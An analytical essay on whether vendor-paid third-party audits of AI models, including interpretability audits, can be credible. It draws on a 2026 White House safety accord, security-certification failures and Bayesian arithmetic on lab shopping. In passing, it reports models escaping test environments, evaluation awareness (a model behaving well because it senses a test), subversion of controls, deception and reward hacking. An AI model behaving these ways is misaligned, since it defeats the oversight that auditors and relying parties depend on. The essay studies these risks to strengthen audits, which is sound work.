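# Making third-party interpretability audits credible when the vendor pays

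## Model audits, security evaluation and the people who rely on them

In a third-party audit of an AI model, an outside organisation checks the developer's claims about the model's safety or about the developer's own safety practices. Some audits use interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, while others use tests of the model's outputs, company documents or conversations with staff. The developer (the auditee) usually commissions the audit and often pays for it. The parties who rely on the result, such as a hospital that buys the model, an insurer or a regulator, have no part in this arrangement and cannot repeat the audit. An audit is credible when these relying parties have good reason to believe it.

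Governments faced the same problem in computer security decades ago. They set up schemes in which vendors pay commercial laboratories to examine their products, and customers read the resulting certificates. The long record of these schemes includes many failures, and AI developers are now hurriedly setting up something similar.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that the companies accepted for their frontier (most capable) models. The companies will monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend)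 during training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board will receive all the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. It created no new legal duty. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026) described the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a single, deliberately light-touch page with a vague reference to future laws.

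The dates came on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first review by the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract by 31 December. Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for the internal standards they would presumably check against.

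It is also unclear what the auditors must examine. In September, they were to assess whether a company's controls work. In the December statement, which The Jerusalem Post carried from Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls means checking whether an organisation has alarms and whether anyone responds to them, while monitoring model safety means examining the model itself more than once. Neither wording requires interpretability, and an auditor could assess controls without examining the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

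The list of deadlines does not name the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the reported terms support the objection.

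Two signatories have named outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord and lists METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, also lists METR, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI presents this pilot as its way of meeting the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found that plausible, but thought the pilot fell well short of the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar concerns.

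Under the accord, nobody outside the companies is responsible for deciding whether such arrangements count. A body that could decide may yet be created. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

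### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

People use these words loosely, and the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". An example helps distinguish them. Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a language-model assistant that reads patient records and ranks patients for follow-up calls. The vendor claims the ranking does not depend on how a patient pays for care.

An evaluation is a measurement. For example, an evaluator takes 10,000 patient records, makes a copy of each that differs only in the insurer's name, runs both versions through the assistant and counts how often the rank changes. This gives a rate, with some uncertainty, but does not determine whether that rate is low enough.

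An audit compares evidence with a claim or standard and ends in a conclusion. The auditor of the hospital assistant would want to know whether the vendor tested the version it sells, whether the records resembled those of real patients, and whether anyone discarded an unfavourable run. She may run her own evaluations or only inspect the vendor's.

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Before the assistant could be certified, somebody would have to write the standard, such as at most one changed rank in 1,000, and hospitals would have to recognise the body that applies it. An audit report can run to sixty pages of qualifications, while a certificate only confirms that the product or organisation met the standard, within a scope that few people read.

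An accreditation body examines a laboratory or audit firm and formally recognises it as competent and impartial enough for a stated kind of work. It does not examine the assistant, so a hospital manager cannot judge the ranking from the words "accredited laboratory" on a report.

Assessments are classified by who performs them. When the vendor tests its own assistant, that is first-party assessment. When the hospital tests it before buying, or hires a consultant to do so, that is second-party assessment, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. Third-party assessment is done by a body that neither supplies the product nor stands to use it. The usual definition does not depend on who pays, so a laboratory remains a third party even if the vendor chose it and pays its bills. Many readers take "third-party" to mean "independent", which is a stronger claim.

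*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to define auditing for AI developers. It defines such an audit as a rigorous check by outsiders, who use extensive and secure access to confidential material to verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and conduct with the standards that apply. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because harm can come from unreleased models or stolen weights. It also proposes grading audits by "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.

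They argue against simply asking companies to publish more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An outsider therefore has to see the evidence and report a conclusion that others can trust. Several of the authors work for organisations that do or sell such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the argument. They still say plainly that most third-party assessments today use only public information and public products, and that a developer that gives assessors more access can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

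### What interpretability adds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists in turn, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. The list for one token at one layer is a vector *h*, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Anyone with white-box access, meaning permission to inspect weights and activations, can record *h* while the model runs. Single entries seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers mostly look for directions, which are weighted combinations of entries.

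A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. It computes

p = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on examples whose labels they know, then test the probe on examples they held back. In the hospital case, an auditor could delete the insurer's name from 5,000 records, store the activations as the assistant reads them, and train a probe to predict the insurer anyway. If the probe does well on the held-back records, the activations carry information about payment, perhaps from postcode and employer. The probe does not show that the ranking uses this information.

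A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are a way around this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions:

*h* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *c* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction and each *f* is the strength with which that direction is present. There are many more directions than entries in *h*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in the standard version, a penalty on the sum of the *f*'s, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Researchers call the directions that remain in use features. To find out what a feature stands for, they read the passages in which it is most active and propose a label, such as "mentions of unpaid bills", which can be wrong.

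A circuit is a set of features or other components, and the connections between them, that carries out part of the computation. In the assistant, a circuit might run from an employer's name, through a feature for low income, to a lower urgency score.

Researchers test such an explanation by changing an activation while the model is running and observing how the output changes. If *v* is a direction of length one, replacing the activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* removes that direction, and replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* strengthens it by α. Researchers can also copy an activation from a run on one record into a run on another. If the auditor removes the payment direction and the ranks of poorer patients rise, that direction helped determine the ranking. She still has to rule out the possibility that the change damaged the model more generally, and the strength of this kind of evidence depends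 on such controls.

By examining features and circuits, an auditor can find causes that nobody thought to test for. If no rank changed in the 10,000 pairs of records, the vendor would pass the output test. But the assistant might still be inferring payment from postcodes, which were identical within each pair. A better output test would vary the postcodes too, but only if someone had thought of it.

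An audit may also find that a model behaves well because the input looks like a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot easily distinguish this from good behaviour in general. With white-box access, she can look for a direction that is active in test-like settings, suppress it and run the test again. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing only the finished model, shortly before release, is insufficient. The other two are that some of the most severe risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model. Interpretability by itself solves neither of these two problems, and studying activations will not show, for example,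 whether anyone reads the alarms.

### Who does the work at present

Goodfire is the clearest case of a company that sells interpretability. This San Francisco public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, offers to interpret other companies' models, extract knowledge from them and help design them. In the OpenAI pilot, Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and it is closer to consultancy than to an audit, as those terms are used above.

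Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But its customers are the developers, and one of them reportedly considered buying it, so Goodfire would have to show that it was independent if it also certified their models to the public.

The other three groups in the pilot are evaluators, and their announced tasks rest mostly on behaviour and records.

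- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. At Anthropic, a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.
- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) their subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training rewards it, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
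- Transluce has six weeks on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for). This is an audit of first-party evaluations.

Apollo Research and Transluce also offer their own products, Watcher and Docent, so evaluators and toolmakers overlap. People also distrust evaluators for reasons other than commercial dependence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

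Accounting and security audit firms are also moving into AI assessment. Desai cites a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a standard report on a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retesting. Such firms know how to document controls and evidence but have less experience with model behaviour, and Desai concedes that neither background qualifies anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

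Governments also have institutes, notably the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Both are publicly funded and have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. As Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes the work difficult for any evaluator.

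### The parts of a security scheme

The security world's most developed arrangement is the Common Criteria, an international standard and scheme for evaluating IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. It dates from the 1990s, when North American and European governments merged their national criteria. A vendor writes down what its product protects against and pays a commercial laboratory to examine the product. The laboratory reports to a government certification body, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. A separate accreditation body checks that the laboratory is fit to do the work. Member states recognise one another's certificates, within limits, so a vendor does not have to repeat the process in every country.

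| Role | Common Criteria | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Makes the claims, submits the product, pays the laboratory | The six developers |
| Laboratory | Accredited commercial firm | "External auditor or evaluator", qualifications open |
| Certification body | Government body | None named |
| Accreditation body | National accreditation service | None named |
| Relying party | Government buyers and other customers | Customers, insurers, regulators, the public |

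The target of evaluation, one of three terms from the scheme that carry over to models, is the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory examines. For the hospital assistant, it would have to include the specific weights, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, and the software that fetches the records. If the vendor retrains the model in March, the February certificate no longer covers the version the hospital runs.

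A protection profile is a document that specifies which threats a class of products must resist and how a laboratory should check that they do. Hospitals could jointly write one for record-ranking assistants, and each vendor would then face the same requirements. Without a profile, the vendor chooses its own claims, so two certified products may have passed quite different tests.

The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how much evidence the laboratory examined and how rigorously. EAL1 involves basic functional testing, while EAL7 requires a formally verified design, meaning a mathematical proof about a model of the product. Buyers often misread the level as a grade for security. A product with a high level but modest claims may protect its users less than one with a lower level and more ambitious claims.

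### Why buyers need such schemes

The economist George Akerlof gave the classic explanation in a 1970 article about used cars. Suppose that half the cars on the market are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, half are lemons worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will then pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners who won't sell a good car for less than $8,000 withdraw. Buyers realize that the remaining cars are lemons, and the price drops to $4,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers value them at more than their owners would accept. Akerlof named several institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Certification also helps by letting the seller of a good product prove its quality.

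The hospital is in the buyer's position. It cannot tell a fair ranking from an unfair one by trying the assistant for a week, and a vendor that spent heavily on fairness has no easy way to show it. A credible audit would help both the hospital and the vendor.

But the quality of an audit is also hard to see. A report that took six people four months can look the same and reach the same conclusion as one that took one person a weekend. If customers cannot tell them apart, the careful firm has higher costs and loses the contract. A commercial auditor made this complaint about the accord in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Accreditation is supposed to supply the missing information about auditors, much as certification does about products. But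 accrediting auditors is harder than licensing mechanics, because someone who has a used car inspected before buying it wants to hear about the faults, whereas a vendor that commissions an audit of its own product would usually prefer that there were none to report.

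## What a pass is worth when the vendor chooses the laboratory

A vendor's wish for a clean report matters mainly because auditors differ in how likely they are to catch a bad model. A vendor that picks its own auditor can choose one that is less likely to catch it.

The worth of a pass is how much it should change a relying party's belief about the model. It should change that belief a lot if the auditor catches most faulty models, and hardly at all if the auditor passes nearly every model.

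### The arithmetic

Suppose that 10% of the record-ranking assistants sold to hospitals are faulty, meaning that how a patient pays affects the ranking. An auditor flags 80% of the faulty assistants (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones (its false alarm rate). Out of 1,000 assistants, 100 are faulty and the auditor passes 20 of them. The other 900 are sound and it passes 855. Hospitals therefore see 875 passed assistants, about 2.3% of which are faulty, compared with 10% of all assistants before the audit.

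The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of something once evidence has come in. Let *B* be the share of models that are faulty before the audit, *D* the detection rate and *A* the false alarm rate. A share *B*(1 − *D*) of all models is faulty and passes, and a share (1 − *B*)(1 − *A*) is sound and passes. So

probability that a passed model is faulty = *B*(1 − *D*) / [*B*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *B*)(1 − *A*)]

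The rule is simpler when written in odds. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − *D*)/(1 − *A*). For this auditor the multiplier is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21.

If the detection rate is only 20%, the multiplier rises to 0.84, and 80 of the 935 passed assistants are faulty, or about 8.6%. A hospital that would not buy at a 10% risk has little more reason to buy at 8.6%, so this pass is almost worthless, although the certificate may look the same.

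A pass should raise a buyer's confidence in a model only if *D* is greater than *A*, meaning that sound models pass more often than faulty ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the same condition for the seals that websites display. If the two rates are equal, a pass should not change the buyer's confidence, and if *D* is lower, a pass should reduce it.

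The 10% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for frontier models. But the multiplier does not depend on it, so the comparison between strict and lenient auditors holds for any starting figure. An auditor also has a separate detection rate for each kind of fault, so one that nearly always catches biased rankings might still miss deception nearly every time.

### Two kinds of lab shopping

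Lab shopping can mean choosing a laboratory because it is likely to be lenient. In the example, switching from the 80% auditor to the 20% auditor quadruples the number of faulty assistants that pass. Even an honest vendor could make that switch, because the lenient laboratory is probably cheaper and quicker, and a vendor that believes in its product may see no reason to pay for a harder examination.

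A vendor can also commission several audits and publish only the best result. This works even if every auditor is strict and honest. Suppose the vendor hires three auditors, each with the 80% detection rate, and publishes a pass if it gets one. All three catch a faulty model with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the vendor gets at least one pass for a faulty model the other 49% of the time. Nearly every sound model gets at least one pass too. About 5.1% of models with a published pass are then faulty, more than twice the figure for a single audit.

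| What the hospital sees | Faulty models that qualify, of 100 | Sound models that qualify, of 900 | Chance that a qualifying model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One pass, detection rate 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| One pass, detection rate 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Best of three audits, detection rate 80% | 48.8 | 899.9 | 5.1% |
| Three passes out of three, all published | 0.8 | 771.6 | 0.1% |

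The last two rows describe the same three auditors doing the same work. The risk behind the pass differs between them by a factor of about fifty, only because the vendor has different publication requirements.

Hidden failures can matter more than the visible pass. Suppose the vendor stops at its first pass, and the hospital learns that it took three attempts. A faulty model has a 12.8% chance of failing twice and then passing, compared with 0.24% for a sound one. There is therefore about an 86% chance that the vendor's model is faulty.

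All these figures for several audits assume that the audits are independent, meaning that a miss by one auditor makes a miss by another no more likely. But auditors who use the same method tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, the second and third audits merely repeat the first. A faulty model then still passes only 20% of the time, so the vendor gains nothing by asking again, but three published passes are also worth no more than one. Real auditors presumably fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. The vendor may also change the model between audits. A later pass is deserved if the vendor repaired the fault, but it may be worth even less than the table indicates if the vendor only removed the symptom that the first auditor noticed.

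### How vendors came to choose

Early American practice gave vendors no choice of laboratory. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces this practice to the Ware Report, written for the Department of Defense in 1970. The report recommended that a computer system be inspected by technical staff acting for the authority responsible for it, for as long as that authority saw fit. The department's standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria or "Orange Book", followed this advice. Engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American classified information, examined the products, so the evaluator belonged to the same government that would rely on the result.

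According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the certification process and then often waited two to three years. By then, the certified product was well behind what other customers were buying. The market for certified products stayed small and expensive.

Europe's Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) took a different approach. Government laboratories kept the highest levels of evaluation, and commercial laboratories did the rest at the vendor's expense, under government regulation. After the Cold War, the Common Criteria adopted this model. Officials hoped it would spread evaluation beyond defence, increase the number of evaluated products and reduce the cost. The range of products did grow, from smart cards to devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. Murdoch and colleagues, though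 severe critics, accept that the change had good economic reasons. An AI developer could make the same case more strongly today, because a three-year evaluation would outlast several generations of models.

The change also made the laboratories financially dependent on the companies they examined. The scheme's designers knew this was a hazard, and expected national authorities to control it by licensing the laboratories and reviewing their work. Vendors reportedly shopped around for lenient laboratories anyway. In Route Fifty's *Under attack*, a 2007 article on the scheme, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro described vendors "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the same outlet that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier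 than American ones. Murdoch and colleagues report complaints from strict laboratories that their standards had lost them business.

All of this evidence comes from critics or competitors, and none of them counted how many vendors switched. A vendor might also leave a laboratory because it is slow or muddled. Still, the rules made it easy to shop for a lenient laboratory. Under mutual recognition, a pass from the most lenient country usually counted as much as any other. Vendors kept their code and much of the evidence secret, so a customer could not repeat the evaluation to find out which laboratories were strict.

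### The payment terminals

In the 2000s, British banks moved to chip cards, which customers use by typing a PIN into a terminal on the shop counter. The terminal has to protect the PIN from dishonest staff and anyone else who has access to the device. Anderson and Fuloria cite the banking industry's protection profile for these terminals, which required that successfully tampering with a single one cost an attacker at least $25,000.

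For *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two of the most popular card terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, on eBay. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that exchanged data with the terminal unencrypted. Both terminals had tamper sensors, but these mostly protected the banks' own secrets and left that exchange exposed. Someone with basic technical skills and a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment could record card details and PINs, then make a magnetic-stripe copy that worked in cash machines abroad.

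Visa had approved both terminals. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico terminal, which the industry advertised as "Common Criteria evaluated". When the researchers asked which laboratory had done the evaluation, APACS would not name it or release the report. Verifone, which made the Dione terminal, also refused, and Ingenico did not reply.

For the Ingenico terminal, "Common Criteria evaluated" meant only that a licensed laboratory had examined the device. No government certification body had reviewed the laboratory's work. Certification would have required that review and made the report public. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the national scheme, did not know about the device. Murdoch and colleagues point out that this removed the pressure on the laboratory, because nobody can withdraw the licence of a firm they cannot identify.

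The banks did not accept the criticism. APACS thought the attack was harder than the researchers had described and refused to withdraw its approval. Visa also questioned how easy the attack was. It was reasonable to dispute the effort involved, but the approval could be justified only if the attack really cost close to $25,000. According to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico terminal before the research appeared.

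On Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog, the researchers blamed a race to the bottom in which manufacturers could choose laboratories that "approve rather than improve" their products. The case doesn't prove that, because the laboratory's name is secret and nobody outside can say why the vendor chose it or whether another would have done better. The researchers also doubted that any small, cheap terminal could meet the profile, in which case an honest laboratory would have had to fail every product it received. The case does show that the pass was worth little to cardholders, who had no way of finding this out. They were also the ones harmed, because in disputes over fraudulent withdrawals, banks cited certification as evidence that the system was secure, often without disclosing the reports.

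As things stand, any assessment under the White House accord will resemble that of the Ingenico terminal in that an outside firm examines the product and nobody with public authority reviews the firm's work.

### The digital tachographs

A tachograph records how long a lorry driver spends driving, so that inspectors can enforce limits on hours. In the late 1990s the European Union planned to replace paper tachographs with a version based on smart cards. Anderson, in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, judged the proposal extremely vulnerable to wholesale forgery of the cards and to manipulation of the system around them. The British government almost certainly knew this, since Brignall (1998), in *Digital tachos 'will be a cowboys' charter'*, reported that the Department of Transport had commissioned the study.

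Britain and Germany objected to French proposals for the standard, which they considered insecure and which would have favoured French suppliers. Anderson and Fuloria say that the French side then wrote a protection profile to suit its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The laboratory reportedly knew about army software but nothing about smart cards. By their account, the British government accepted a standard it disliked rather than attack the work of a laboratory in its own licensing scheme, which would have damaged confidence in that scheme.

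Anderson took part in this dispute, so his version needs checking. Hansard (1998) shows that Britain did not simply give way. In November of that year, the minister Glenda Jackson told the House of Commons that the government had secured an amendment to the framework regulation. It required experts familiar with current tampering techniques to test, before approval, whether the system could resist attempts to alter drivers' hours. But the technical specification was still being prepared, so the amendment does not show how demanding the tests eventually became.

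If Anderson and Fuloria are right, the French side shopped for a favorable profile as well as a favorable laboratory. An evaluator can honestly confirm that a profile is clear and consistent even though it omits the attacks that matter. The evaluator will then detect almost none of those attacks, however careful they are.

### GCHQ's answer

GCHQ replied to the terminal researchers in February 2008. It agreed that uncontrolled competition between laboratories could cause a race to the bottom, but argued that the Common Criteria had the necessary controls. The national accreditation service regularly checks British laboratories against ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and also audits the certification body. The certification body takes a direct part in each evaluation, making sure that the vendor's security claims are valid and that suitable testing has taken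 place. Vendors may choose any laboratory, but a single British body supervises all the British laboratories, and the national schemes assess one another. The researchers had complained that no laboratory ever seemed to lose its licence, and GCHQ answered that this could equally mean that gentler methods worked.

Much of this is fair. The terminals never went through the supervised process, so their failure is not evidence that supervision fails. The lack of withdrawn licences is ambiguous. To settle the matter, someone would have to give several laboratories the same flawed product and compare their findings, and neither side offered such a comparison.

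The answer is weaker on two points. First, GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated" as long as nobody wrote "certified", but cardholders could not be expected to know the difference. Second, a strict British body cannot stop a vendor from going to an easier laboratory abroad, whose certificate Britain would then recognise. GCHQ tried to address this through regular contact and mutual assessment between schemes, but Paller's complaint suggests that the schemes were still not equally strict.

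Supervision of this kind probably does keep the detection rate above some minimum, because a laboratory that skips the testing altogether risks exposure by the certification body. Vendors can still look for the laboratory closest to that minimum, and in the tachograph dispute the country that supervised the laboratory had a reason to leave a bad result alone. Audits under the accord have no such supervision, and so no minimum. GCHQ's argument is therefore no reason to trust these audits, even if it was right about the Common Criteria.

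### Who applies for a certificate

A certificate can also mislead because of who asks for one. Adverse selection occurs when an offer attracts mostly the people its maker would rather avoid, as when sick people are keener than healthy ones to buy life insurance. Edelman looked for this effect among websites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe.

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. To measure how websites actually behaved, Edelman used SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them automatically. Its software entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman matched SiteAdvisor's ratings to TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most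 popular sites.

Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 uncertified sites (2.5%). A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have become more suspicious. Certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He checked this because complicated sites might be more likely both to seek certification and to fail automatic tests, since they have more features to test.

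TRUSTe (2006) disputed the result when an earlier version appeared, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the others had to make changes first. It described SiteAdvisor as a useful monitoring tool with no authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out had never held a seal and was on the membership list because of a database error.

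The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly valid. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, for example, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses. But visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably cared about spyware and junk mail as well as the wording of a privacy policy. Errors in the membership list probably don't explain the gap, since it would disappear only if more than half of the 50 bad sites were errors. TRUSTe's record was another reason for doubt. The FTC (2015), the American consumer-protection agency, approved a final settlement of its complaint that the company had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

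A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1%) untrustworthy. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but stricter vetting could explain the difference. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, and the programme examined them in more detail. This made certification slow, and few sites had joined by the time the programme closed to new applicants.

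Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of the 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures assume that each site's later conduct reflects its conduct at the time. One explanation is that reputable founding companies gave the seal a good name, and less reputable ones then profited from it before the public noticed.

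The earlier formula needs one more term to cover this. If faulty vendors are twice as likely as sound ones to apply, the odds that a passed model is faulty double. With the strict auditor from the example, a passed model is then faulty about 4.5% of the time, still well below the original 10%, so a strict audit can make up for a poor set of applicants. With the lenient auditor, which filters out few faulty models, the figure is about 16%, and the hospital would do better to choose a model at random.

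Anderson and Fuloria state the general condition that a certificate must be cheaper for a good vendor to obtain than for a bad one. Whether it is depends on how often auditors detect faulty models. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and a vendor keeps commissioning independent audits until one passes. A vendor with a sound model will spend about $105,000 on average. A vendor with a faulty model will spend an average of $500,000 if the auditors are strict, but only $125,000 if they are lenient. If a pass brings in $1 million of extra profit, however, even the vendor that expects to spend $500,000 will carry on, and eventually every model on the market will have a pass.

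This kind of adverse selection should be modest among the accord's six signatories, since all of them have promised to hire an auditor. It could be a bigger problem among smaller companies, for whom an audit is optional. Another audit presumably costs a frontier developer little compared with the income from a major release, so cost alone will not stop it from trying again.

### Shopping for a model audit

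Most obviously, a company can shop for its auditor. Common Criteria laboratories at least share a method, but AI auditors range from accountants who inspect controls to researchers who study activations. A company could hire a firm that reads policies if its training run was troubling, or one that looks only at the model if its procedures were careless, and still meet its commitment to hire an external auditor. Assigning auditors at random or paying them from a common pool of fees would take this choice away from the company, as a later section discusses.

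The choice of questions leaves just as much room to influence the result. The vendor of the hospital assistant could ask an auditor to vary the insurer's name in each record but not the postcode. In an interpretability audit, someone must also choose which layers to examine, which features to look for and how strong a signal must be to count. Suppose an auditor trains probes at forty layers, finds a worrying signal at some of them and reports only a layer where there was none. This is much like commissioning forty audits and publishing one, although the forty results would be far from independent. A team can drift into this kind of selective reporting without intending to deceive, particularly if the client reads the drafts.

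A company can influence an audit by choosing when it happens. It can run an auditor's published tests in private and invite the auditor only when it expects to pass. This private testing is useful if it leads the company to repair the faults it finds, but harmful if the company merely trains the model to pass those tests. The company can also schedule the audit before the last round of training, so the auditor examines a model that customers will never use. Or it can wait until just before release, when the auditor has too little time to find much.

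Control over publication makes the other kinds of shopping safer for the company, because a failure does it no harm if nobody hears of it. If a company hires three evaluators and each needs its consent to publish, the best-of-three calculation applies directly. To judge a published pass, a hospital or an insurer would need to know how many assessments of the model the company commissioned and what happened to the others. The published terms of the accord do not require a company to disclose either.

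## What the evaluation covers, and for how long

A vendor that hires one strict auditor and publishes the whole report can still mislead hospitals, because it usually also decides what the auditor examines. The certificate may be entirely accurate but have little to do with the product a hospital runs.

Four choices set the scope of an evaluation:

- the object, such as a chip, the software on it or the whole system
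- the configuration, meaning the settings, connected equipment and surroundings in which the laboratory examines the object
- the threats that the object has to resist, and how the laboratory checks that it does
- the period for which the result holds, and the changes that end it early

ISO/IEC (2024), which publishes the Common Criteria standard, warns in a draft of the latest edition that an evaluation "has meaning only in the context of" the properties and methods that the laboratory used. It advises buyers to consider whether that context fits their own situation. Many buyers have not done so, as the following cases illustrate.

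### Accurate certificates that misled buyers

The IBM 4758 was a card that banks installed in their computers to store cryptographic keys and control their use. It was the first product to reach level 4, the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. An attacker trying to open it had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation left out the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the IBM software that determined what users could do with the keys.

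This software was supposed to prevent any one person from learning the most sensitive keys. But it still accepted a weaker kind of key for compatibility with older systems, and its rules for keeping weak and strong keys apart had a gap. A dishonest insider could combine permitted commands to extract the strong keys without setting off any sensors. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate did not cover this software, and IBM made little effort to tell them. The Ware Report had warned in 1970 against running uncertified parts alongside certified ones, since tests might not establish that the boundary between them would hold. Murdoch and colleagues add that there is still no general method for reasoning about a system whose parts differ in trustworthiness.

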